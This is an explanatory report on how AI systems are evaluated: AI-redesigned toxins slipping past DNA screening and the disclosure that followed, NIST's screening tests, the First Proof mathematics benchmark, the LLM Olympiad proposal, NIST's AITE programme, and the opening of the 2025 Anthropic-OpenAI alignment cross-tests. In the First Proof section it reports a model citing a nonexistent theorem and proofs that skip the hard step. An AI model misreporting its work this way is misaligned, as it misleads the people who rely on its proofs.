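The 97% is an average over the products, so the weakest one did worse. The makers were also repairing their software as part of the same project, so the figure is not a score on a held-out test. "Likeliest to work" is a computer prediction, because the team did not make the dangerous proteins. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a laboratory experiment in which NIST, Microsoft and Twist made redesigned versions of safe proteins instead. Versions with the right predicted structure did not necessarily keep their function. This suggests that many of the undetected designs would have been harmless, but the software makers could not have known which ones, and they were right to fix the problem first.

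### Two years from discovery to publication

The team modelled its response on how software companies handle a newly found security flaw, first telling those who could fix it, then telling the public once it was fixed. Beal asked early on, "Who can we safely tell?" The team reasoned that anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include.

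| Date | Who learned of the weakness |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The two manufacturers, then a few trusted contacts, including officials at the White House science office |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who also received details of the improved software |
| December 2024 | The public, through a preprint that left out much of the data |
| October 2025 | Readers of *Science*, in a fuller paper with the most sensitive data held back |

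Wittmann told Microsoft Research that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two, and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish and how.

The wait until July 2024 is easy to defend, since the team needed to know that the repairs worked on more than one toxin. The consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries, so its announcement reached much of the industry at once, though not necessarily manufacturers outside the consortium. The later delay had less to do with safety than with the lack of an agreed procedure for publishing such work. Some of the experts consulted wanted to publish everything, so that others could build defences, and some wanted to publish nothing. Peer reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had left out of its paper.

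### Graded access to the data

The team's answer was to publish the paper and place the sensitive data with IBBIS, which gives them out under conditions. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, told Microsoft Research how the team decided what to restrict. For each item, they asked how much easier it would make things for someone who wanted to do harm and already had the public tools. They sorted the restricted material into three tiers:

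1. The redesigned sequences.
2. The sequences together with a record of whether the software had flagged each one.
3. The computer code that produced and tested them.

The second tier is more sensitive than the first because it would tell a criminal which designs had got through.

Researchers applying to IBBIS for access state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can contest. The rules allow IBBIS to release data once the danger has passed, and set out how to hand the archive to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement,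 and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed graded access for dangerous information.

Critics can object that restricting the data prevents replication. Readers of *Science* cannot recalculate the detection rates or check the list of designs for mistakes, so they have to trust results that reflect well on several of the authors' employers. Microsoft replies that approved researchers can repeat and extend the work. Alexanian adds that access should be easy for anyone with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data, and that the final paper contains much more information than the preprint. The scheme is open to qualified scientists in any country, unlike a classified government test.

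The reply is partly convincing, because a restricted archive is much better than none and publishing the second tier would be reckless. But IBBIS is not neutral, since one of its staff helped write the paper, it develops screening software itself, and Microsoft pays for the archive. Anyone who wants to challenge the study has to ask one of its participants for permission. IBBIS could address much of this concern by publishing how many requests it approves and refuses, and by inviting a group with no connection to the authors to repeat the analysis.

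Another worry is that such controls could slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this worry about a broader proposal to restrict biological data, which might have covered much of the early work on the coronavirus. The objection is weaker against the Microsoft scheme, which restricts one set of artificial designs and the code behind them, because doctors facing a new outbreak would not need either.

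### A second round and monthly tests

James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, wanted someone to repeat the Microsoft study every six months because the AI tools it used were already two years old. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) followed up by testing the four improved products on shorter fragments of the earlier designs. The 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones used for comparison yielded about 870,000 fragments. The paper calls the software makers Provider 1 to Provider 4, and IBBIS again controls access to the data.

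Two of the four products did well without further changes, even on the shortest fragments that US guidance was due to cover from October 2026. Of the other two, one had missed too many dangerous fragments and one had raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. These results are reassuring about the earlier repairs, but the test was not the repeat that Diggans had asked for. The researchers reused designs from the first study, and kept only those that at least three of the four products had already caught at full length. The test could therefore show whether the software still recognised these designs in pieces, but not how well it would detect designs from newer AI tools. Wittmann and colleagues expect software that relies on similarity to known threats to become less effective as those tools improve.

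NIST has turned its comparison into a regular test for DNA manufacturers, which may run the same software with different settings. Since August 2025 it has supplied a new set of 1,000 sequences each month to three partners: IBBIS, SecureDNA and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Manufacturers obtain the set from a partner, label each sequence and return the labels for scoring. Only 200 dangerous and 200 harmless sequences count towards the score. The other 600 hide which ones are scored and let NIST try out sequences for later tests. The partners send NIST anonymised results, so NIST, a government laboratory, does not learn which manufacturers failed. Two of the partners also make screening software, which is a conflict of interest if their own customers take the test.

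As of July 2026, the median sensitivity was 96.75% and the median accuracy 97.88%, according to NIST. Both are above the pass marks, but a median doesn't show how the weakest manufacturers performed. A single month's result also depends partly on luck. A manufacturer can miss at most nine of the 200 dangerous sequences and still pass. If its true sensitivity is 96.75% and its misses are independent, it will miss 6.5 on average but will fail, by missing ten or more, in about one month in eight. It would be fairer to base a decision on a few months' results than on one.

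A company with good software may also fail to act on its warnings. Starting in June 2025, NIST placed twelve orders with several manufacturers for DNA containing fragments of viruses, which it needed for its own reference materials. The manufacturers asked questions or made other checks before supplying nine of the orders, and supplied the other three without any. NIST gives three possible reasons for the lack of checks: the company did not screen, its software classified the sequence as safe, or it recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Because NIST ordered under its own name, the exercise could not show how the companies would treat a suspicious stranger. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of manufacturers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by 2030.

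These tests may soon become more important. On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders of 50 base pairs or more. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. In October, NIST's monthly test still used fragments of 200 base pairs, and NIST was working on a version with 50. The policy also gives NIST much of the work of implementing the rules, but not enough money to do it. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but warned that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time.

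If approval comes to depend on a test like the monthly one, manufacturers will have more reason to tune their software to it, and the government will need to know which of them failed. NIST could receive the scores with manufacturers' names attached without making them public. Customers outside federally funded science could still use unapproved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close this gap.

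## First Proof: unpublished mathematics problems for AI systems

First Proof tests whether AI systems can prove statements taken from current mathematical research. Eleven mathematicians started the first round, or "batch", in February 2026 by publishing ten problems whose solutions they had found but not made public. For about a week, anyone could try any system on them. Nobody could tell how much of the work in the answers was human, so from the second batch on, the organisers ran every system themselves.

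### The open week in February

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that most mathematical tests of AI use contest questions, which are unlike research. If a test uses questions from published research, a system may find the answers in the literature. The organisers therefore chose questions from their own work, mostly lemmas, which are small results proved on the way to a larger one. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less. Like CASP's protein structures, the answers existed but were not public.

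The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form and released readable versions about a week later. This kept the answers secret and committed the organisers to them before they saw anyone else's attempt. Participants could use the internet, and the organisers asked them to share complete transcripts of their work with the AI. The organisers set no formal grading scheme and did not yet consider the ten questions a proper benchmark.

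The problems were not kept completely secret. While choosing them, the organisers tested about 20 candidate problems on commercial models. They turned off the option that lets companies train on chats, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, also reported that an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of the proof for problem 1, and that a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed. In the organisers' own tests, AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct, and the sketch did not help the systems with problem 1.

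OpenAI entered an internal model that it was still training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model solved problems 9 and 10 at first and, in the company's estimation, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI was therefore testing a series of versions of the model. It initially thought six of its ten proofs were probably correct, but later withdrew its claim about problem 2.

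OpenAI described its human supervision as limited. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify parts of proofs after experts had commented. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style. For some problems they submitted the best of a few attempts, which is a form of selective reporting. The official answers were still encrypted, so staff had to use mathematical judgement to choose the best attempt. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

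Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objected that this help was strictly against First Proof's rules, which barred human mathematical input. But the organisers had no way to enforce them, and OpenAI at least disclosed what it had done. Other entries seemed to come from week-long conversations between people and models. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked Howlett, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" A transcript can help answer that question, but participants can omit parts of it.

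### How the second batch worked

For the second batch, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and wrote much stricter rules, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Each entry had to be a harness, a computer program that calls AI models through an API, and the models had to be publicly available by 28 May 2026. A harness may divide a problem into steps, call models many times and check their work, or just send one prompt. Each harness had to attempt all ten problems within 24 hours, without human help or a second try. Entrants also had to let First Proof publish their code, logs and answers.

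Mathematicians from outside the organising team supplied the problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They wrote statements in advance about how original and difficult their solutions were, so that they could not revise their opinion after seeing how the AI systems did. They also promised not to discuss the problems with an AI system except under zero data retention.

In late April the contributors tested several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the problems under those terms, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two problems because the answers followed too easily from published work. None of the models solved any of the final ten, so the test was somewhat harder for such models than a random selection of lemmas would have been. The contributors did not test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention.

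First Proof ran the four entries on its own Amazon cloud account between 28 May and 1 June. For each one, it started a new machine, copied in the harness and the problems, collected the answers and logs, and shut the machine down. First Proof had a working copy of each harness, as in model submission, but it reached the underlying models by query access. Entrants could not step in during a run, which almost ruled out human help. First Proof still had to trust that the companies were using the same models for its queries as for their customers'.

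Those companies also received the questions in readable form, apparently without zero data retention in the case of GPT-5.5 Pro. This exposure did little harm because each system had only one attempt and First Proof published the questions on 10 June, but a coordinator who wanted to reuse them could not have accepted it.

Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the proofs. The editors had replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot. Two or three referees read each proof and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error called for only minor revisions if the referees judged that a competent mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct proof could not fall below "minor revisions", however badly written.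 The editors then combined the referees' opinions into one verdict, and the top two ratings counted as a pass.

### What the four systems achieved

Academic teams wrote three of the harnesses. The fourth entry was GPT-5.5 Pro itself, which received one prompt per problem from OpenAI.

| System | Main model | Proofs that passed | Cost of the run | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus and others) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
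| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

The systems produced 39 proofs instead of 40, because errors in OpenAI's API stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6. Seventeen passed, including five judged essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof, and two more had a proof that might be repaired with substantial work. No system made much progress on problem 4, in metric geometry. Momus also had technical faults, so its score is a poor measure of Gemini's ability.

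UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as the plain model and received passing grades on the same five problems. ProofCouncil gained more from the extra spending. It solved problem 5, on random processes, with a new approach that impressed the referees, and it would probably have solved problem 6 too, since the plain model did. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) therefore credited the best system with six or seven correct answers. But ProofCouncil's failed attempt at problem 4 cost $951.

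A pass did not always mean that a system had settled the question. Problem 3 concerned non-negative weights w₁, …, w_m that add up to 1. Each weight is selected independently with probability p, and the question was for which p the selected weights always satisfy

Pr[total selected weight ≥ p] ≥ p

With three weights of 1/3 and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two weights are selected, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. That is less than 0.4, so the inequality fails for this p. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for p = 1/k with any positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k with k at least 6. The contributors had instead proved that it holds whenever p is at most 10⁻⁴⁶. Neither answer was complete, but the referees passed ProofCouncil's because it was correct and partly new.

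Problem 2 showed that a model can draw on closely related published work even when the solution itself is unpublished. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had adapted it from a problem he solved in a published paper about Möbius bands, and three systems passed by translating that proof to the new setting. This takes some skill, and people do it too, but it is weaker evidence of originality than the solution to problem 5. Some of the answers copied the paper's terms and labels without citing it.

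The referees also saw many proofs that explained routine steps in great detail and skipped the hard one. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the contributor that contains no such theorem. First Proof needs so many specialists because an automatic check of a short final answer would not catch this kind of failure, and a referee outside the field could easily miss it.

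Nature described the second batch as the first test to combine research-level problems, their absence from training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Later scores on the same problems are harder to interpret. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the UCLA entry, report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that a newer harness passed on all ten. But an AI verifier judged those proofs instead of referees, one pass was for a partial result, and some searches continued beyond a single run.

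### The third batch

The third batch followed in October 2026, with proofs of up to 12 pages. The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof also introduced negative scores, so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five entries. OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic entered a harness called Siege built on Claude Opus 5.5, and academic teams entered ProofCouncil and MerLean, which both now used GPT-6 Astra. The fifth, Humanize, ran on Kimi K3, a Moonshot model whose weights anyone can download.

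First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven for $36. Every problem had at least one correct answer. Siege left some problems unanswered, according to First Proof's chart of the results. Humanize spent about $2,000 and got none right. Its failure suggests that open-weight models are well behind on such problems, but it was the only entry that used one, and a different harness might have done better with the same model.

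First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than before. This is correct for OpenAI's model, but ProofCouncil had passed on only six in June, so First Proof seems to be counting the one it lost to the API failure. Ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. A system that can solve 60% of such problems will average six out of ten, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 between batches. The fall in cost is much clearer, since OpenAI's model cost less than a third as much as before.

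Attribution improved but was still poor. The referees considered the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027, in which it will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

### What the public-models rule leaves out

The rule that entrants may use only public models excludes the strongest ones. OpenAI's February entry, which used an internal model, would not have qualified for the later batches. In May 2026, while First Proof was preparing to test GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The second batch therefore measured the abilities of models that mathematicians could buy access to in June, and provided little information about the companies' unreleased models.

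The rule is reasonable given that the organisers wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they can use. It also lets others rerun the harnesses, at least until a provider changes or withdraws the model. But people who need early warning of new abilities would learn more from a test of unreleased models. In February the organisers were open to special agreements for testing such models before the questions came out. They could still run a separate category for unreleased models and mark the results as less certain.

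AI mathematics has since advanced far beyond these scores. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results on long-standing open problems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) notes that in September the company published a 166-page proof that settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these as full solutions, and that 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

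These achievements are much harder than the lemmas in First Proof, but they don't show how often a system succeeds. OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, and the company released the prompts for only ten. Terence Tao has complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, often without disclosing the costs or the extent of human help. First Proof reports all of this information. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao singles out First Proof as an independent assessment under controlled conditions, though he also belonged to the UCLA team that took part in the second batch.

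### Donations from the companies under test

The first batch had no dedicated funding, and none of its organisers worked for or advised AI companies. The second batch needed money for meetings, referees and computing. Problem contributors still had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026, but the foundation asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it was considering for the test. Anthropic and OpenAI donated, and both entered systems in the third batch. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, and DARPA also supported the third batch.

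First Proof uses the companies' money to create problems and assess answers, which includes modest research funding for the referees. It does not pay its editors or directors from this money. Grants from other foundations paid for testing academic systems. The donors did not receive the solutions, the referees did not know whose proofs they were reading, and anyone can now read the proofs and reports, so it would be hard for a donor to buy a better grade. A donor could have more influence on decisions such as which systems to admit, because First Proof will want money for the next batch.

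FrontierMath, an earlier set of several hundred difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a closer tie to a participant. OpenAI paid for it and, according to Abouzaid and colleagues, had access to some of the problems and solutions. The public could see only 12 examples. Most answers are a number or a formula, so a program can mark them automatically and a developer can easily use them to train a model.

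This arrangement is open to objection even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, because its competitors took the test without the same access to the problems and answers, and outsiders could not check whether that access had improved OpenAI's scores. Epoch could have accepted the money and withheld the answers, as First Proof did with its donors. A few examples would be enough for a funder to judge the quality of what it had paid for.

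A newer test from Epoch avoids the problem because it has no answers to share. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asks for proofs or disproofs in Lean of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Five AI systems had $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the rest scored zero. The test is a better guide to the limits of current models than First Proof, but a poor way to compare models that all score near zero.

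### The LLM Olympiad

First Proof asks only for proofs, and everyone knows this in advance. The LLM Olympiad, which Cruz and Aji proposed in March 2026, would extend a similar procedure to language models in general. Participants would not know the type of task in advance. They would have only a syllabus that set the format of questions and answers, the scoring rules, the tools and the limits on computing, such as 30 seconds per question and 1,000 characters per answer. Such limits would rule out a contest like First Proof's second batch, in which one entrant spent 41 times as much as another.

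The organisers would collect tasks through an open call, and people who wrote tasks could not enter models in the same round. The organisers would then encrypt the tasks and scoring code and publish a hash of the file, a fingerprint that cannot be used to reconstruct it. A matching hash after the event would prove that the file had not changed, but someone could still have seen the tasks beforehand, so the organisers would also have to restrict access and exclude people with conflicts of interest.

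Keeping an entry unchanged during the event is simple with an open-weight model, because the organisers run their own copy. With a closed model, they would depend on the owner's promise not to change it. To detect changes, the organisers could ask some questions twice. If a service converts 3/4 to 75% the first time and to 0.75% the second, it may have changed, though an unchanged model can also give inconsistent answers by chance.

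If the organisers found a fault in the common test program, they would disclose it, correct it and rerun all the entries. Afterwards they would release the tasks and the program. A participant could still try many versions privately before the deadline, but would have to choose one without knowing the tasks, so it could not pick the version that happened to do best on them.

Cruz and Aji acknowledge several limits. Sealed tasks may still resemble something in a model's training data. The test program may contain mistakes, and a mistake in a central program affects everyone. A handful of tasks may favour some models by accident. Cruz and Aji would reduce this risk by aiming for a wide range of abilities and reporting each task separately. It may also be hard to persuade people to write good tasks for an event with no reputation. Nobody had run a pilot when they wrote, so the case for the whole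 procedure is based on the faults of existing tests and on precedents for its parts.

Closed models remain the hardest problem, because evaluators cannot tell from a version number whether a service secretly sends questions to another model or uses undisclosed tools. Cruz and Aji would therefore report closed and open-weight models as separate levels of assurance, and make their strongest claims only for the open ones. Judging by First Proof's third batch, the most trustworthy results would then be for some of the weaker systems.

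## NIST's AI Technology Evaluation: the model goes to the government

On 27 July 2026 NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on private test data. A coordinator that holds its own copy of a model can be sure that nobody changes it between runs, which the proposed LLM Olympiad could not guarantee for closed models. But companies rarely give outsiders copies of their best models.

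### Two kinds of participant

AITE needs test data as well as models. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, a data provider submits a meaningful task and an original dataset that others cannot access. In return, it receives careful measurements of how top models perform. A physics laboratory, for example, could find out whether any model can read its measurements, without having to build a test or publish its data. Developers, whom NIST calls model providers, learn how their models compare with others on the same data.

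One weakness is that a data provider that also develops AI could train a model on its own dataset and then submit that model. NIST could prevent this by barring data providers from their own tests, as the LLM Olympiad would bar people who write tasks.

NIST promises in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a page of questions and answers, to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is not secret but that officials must still safeguard. However, NIST (2026) lists security good enough for such data among the goals for the finished programme in its road map. The goal seems to concern test data rather than models, but a company would want to know how far the work has got before handing anything over.

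NIST posts every submitted system's results with the developer's name, but keeps names out of its tests of DNA screening. AITE's first tests measure accuracy at useful tasks, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes AITE as focused on safety. NIST tests the most advanced models at a separate centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The first three tests

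All three tests are for vision language models, which take images and text and reply in text.

| Test | Trials | What the model must decide | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | How likely it is that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variants | 10,000 | Whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Whether three video frames show evidence of an event | Detection cost |

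Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons and may be useful in quantum computers. To tune one, researchers vary the voltages around it and map its electrical response. The model sees part of such a map and gives three probabilities, p₁, p₂ and p₃. NIST (2026) compares them with the correct values, q₁, q₂ and q₃:

error = [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²] / 3

Suppose the image certainly shows one dot, and the model gives 0.2 for no dot, 0.7 for one and 0.1 for two. The error is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.047. The final score is the average error over all the images. An algorithm based on the physics of the devices produced the correct values, and four experts checked them by eye.

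The genome test concerns variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a standard reference. Software finds them by comparing pieces of sequenced DNA with the reference, and people then check the difficult cases. In each trial, the model receives an image of the sequencing data for a small region and a list of supposed variants. The score is the average of the rate at which the model accepts lists containing a mistake (misses) and the rate at which it rejects correct lists (false alarms). NIST (2026) chose difficult regions because most of the genome contains no variants.

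The public safety test is meant to help emergency services watch many cameras at once. Its frames come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance. If there is an event, the model receives frames from its start, middle and end, in order. This makes the task easier than live monitoring, where nobody has marked when the event starts and ends.

### Detection cost

Detection cost combines misses and false alarms according to how much harm each does and how often real events occur. The formula in the public safety test plan, from NIST (2026), is

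C = C_miss × P_event × P_miss + C_fa × (1 − P_event) × P_fa

P_miss is the share of events the model misses, and P_fa is the share of harmless scenes it flags. C_miss and C_fa are the costs of one miss and one false alarm, which the plan sets at 1 and 20. P_event is the assumed share of real scenes that contain an event, which NIST sets at 1%.

NIST then divides C by the cost of the better of two strategies that ignore the images: always answering "no" or always answering "yes". With these weights, "no" is better and costs 1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 gives

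normalised cost = P_miss + 1,980 × P_fa

A perfect model scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores 1.

A model that misses 10% of events and flags 1% of harmless scenes has a normalised cost of 0.10 + 1,980 × 0.01 = 19.9, so by this measure it is about twenty times worse than having no system. The weights are strange for an emergency service because they treat a false alarm as twenty times as bad as a missed emergency. NIST may have printed them the wrong way round. With a weight of 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the better strategy without images would still be to always answer "no", but the same model would score about 0.15, much better than having no system.

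The plan also has a leftover phrase about matching a "target individual", so NIST probably adapted the formula from a test of identifying people, where a false match could well be worse than a miss.

### One model on the leaderboard

AITE started with results from one system, which NIST calls Example Model 1 and describes as an open-source model released in autumn 2025. The evaluation period opened in August, and on 14 August the leaderboard in NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only that model.

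On two of the tests, the model did worse than it would have by giving the same answer every time. Its mean squared error on quantum dots was 0.27, while answering one-third for every possibility would have scored no worse than 0.22. On the genome test, its average error rate was 56%, against 50% for a constant answer. The margin of error was about one percentage point, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. The model may have consistently misread the images or the instructions.

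Its detection cost of 0.0688 looks excellent but is hard to interpret. The test has only 3,000 trials, so under the printed formula a single false alarm would add at least 1,980 / 3,000 = 0.66 to the score. The model must therefore have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events, unless NIST used different weights or left out the final division. The leaderboard gives only the combined score, and NIST could remove the doubt by also publishing the two error rates.

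The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST will accept very few new tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. The second will add a small number of tests of more varied kinds, and the third a large number. The fourth is for long-term growth. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated process, but it gives no dates and says progress depends on its capacity and how many people take part. AITE belongs to the same shrinking NIST laboratory as TREC, so testing could be slow. For now, NIST warns against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new ones.

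### Must a developer deliver the weights?

NIST says it will test any model that can "adhere to the API". In most of the AI industry, this would suggest query access, but in NIST's older tests an API is the set of commands that a delivered program must respond to. It is unclear from the overview, road map and test plans for AITE which meaning applies. Developers must also accept a separate participation agreement.

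The rest of the design also suggests that developers deliver their models to NIST. NIST promises a sequestered environment, closed off from outsiders, and says that nobody will use the test data to train a model. If NIST only had query access, it would have to send the images to the developer's computers and rely on the developer not to train on them. In another test, of programs that look for hidden sabotage in AI models, NIST runs each submission on a virtual machine with no network connection, so the program could not pass the questions to a model elsewhere.

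NIST has also combined the two methods. For a test of how well systems recognise activities in video, such as a person opening a car's trunk, NIST's *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019) invited participants in the main exercise to supply runnable software as well. NIST ran this software on hidden videos, using its own hardware. AITE could offer a similar choice, with query access for less sensitive data, but would then have to label the two kinds of result separately.

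### Face recognition tests

NIST's tests of face recognition are the best evidence that companies will submit proprietary systems. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), developers encrypt and submit compiled software, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. The software must work on NIST's test hardware. NIST may use it only for the agreed test and for rerunning earlier tests to correct errors, and may not share it without permission.

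Participation is free and open to organisations worldwide, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. But a developer cannot enter anonymously or withdraw quietly after NIST has received the software. Companies may use their results for their own purposes if they state that NIST does not endorse them, a much looser rule than TREC's ban on advertising. NIST has since renamed the programme and split it in two, but the procedures for taking part have not changed, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.

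The hidden test data can be very large and sensitive. The main dataset in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) has 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. NIST could hardly send these to every participant, so having them submit outputs instead of software would be impractical even if nobody cheated. The software is also not allowed to learn from the photographs during the test.

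In the verification test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. NIST sets each program's threshold so that all the programs wrongly match photographs of different people at the same rate, then compares how often they fail to match photographs of the same person. Unlike detection cost, this method doesn't require choosing a weight for each kind of error.

Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* reports that 296 developers submitted 814 verification programs between 2017 and September 2022. Its *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports two new developers and half a dozen returning ones in a 2026 round of the test.

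This record is only limited encouragement for AITE. NIST notes that developers almost always ship face recognition software to customers, who use it as it is, so giving NIST much the same software adds little risk. The owners of the largest proprietary language models sell access to the models' outputs and keep the weights, so submitting a model to NIST would be an exception to how they do business.

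### TIRA and TIREx

Universities have built general platforms for model submission, an approach that Hanbury and colleagues call evaluation as a service. TREC now uses one of these platforms, TIRA, for its test of automatic judges. Participants upload their software in a container, a package with everything the program needs to run. TIRA runs the program on the hidden data without an internet connection, so the program cannot send the data out.

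TIREx applies this method to search systems. It ran 50 retrieval approaches on 32 shared tasks, 1,600 runs in total, in less than a week. If developers had submitted outputs instead, they would have had to prepare 32 sets of answers for each system. A coordinator with the software can also run an old system on a new test years later, even if its developers have moved on. That would help show whether a field has progressed or its tests have become easier.

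The 50 approaches were standard methods, and most were small enough to run many times on shared university computers. TIREx therefore shows how well model submission works when the programs are small and their owners are willing to hand them over.

### Could the largest models take part?

The case for submitting models is strong when it is feasible. NIST can rule out human help, reuse its hidden questions, and repeat a run if a score looks wrong. But a developer can still submit a specially tuned version. NIST's face recognition agreement explicitly allows programs that are not on sale, so a good result may be weak evidence about the product customers get.

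Model size is an obstacle, but probably not the decisive one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and has to be split across several AI chips. But AITE's first tests total only 13,641 questions, so NIST would need the machines only briefly and could rent them. If it did, the weights would also be on a cloud company's computers.

Sending a model to NIST is harder when the model runs on special hardware. Google designs its own AI chips, and moving a model to another kind of chip takes engineering work and can slightly change its answers. The developer could lend NIST a machine with the model already installed, but NIST would then have to check that the machine had no outside connection and kept no hidden record of the questions.

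Theft of the weights is the most serious obstacle, and government networks can be hacked. Nextgov reported in June 2026 that hackers had breached an information-sharing network at the Department of Homeland Security, and in July that the breach had twice been ruled a false positive before it was confirmed. That department is separate from NIST, and AI companies can be hacked too, but a second copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft.

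The face recognition agreement would not reassure an AI company much. NIST promises to protect the software as it protects its own confidential information, with "no less than a reasonable degree of care". Participants also agree not to file claims against the US government over the test. A face recognition developer might accept these terms to get a trusted public score, but a company whose main asset is one set of weights has far more to lose and can already publish scores from other tests.

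AITE is therefore likely to work best for academic systems, smaller commercial models and open-weight models, which NIST can download without the developer's help. Evaluating these would still be useful to a laboratory that wants a model it can run on its own private data. To include the largest proprietary models, NIST would probably have to accept query access and give up some control over the questions, or use a secure enclave that hides the weights from NIST as well.

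## Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's language models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company let the other query its models but did not share the weights. No outside body set the tasks or checked the scores. The tests assessed alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, rather than capability.

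OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The Claude models can run with or without this step. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models, such as filters, because they would have interfered with the tests.

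### What OpenAI found

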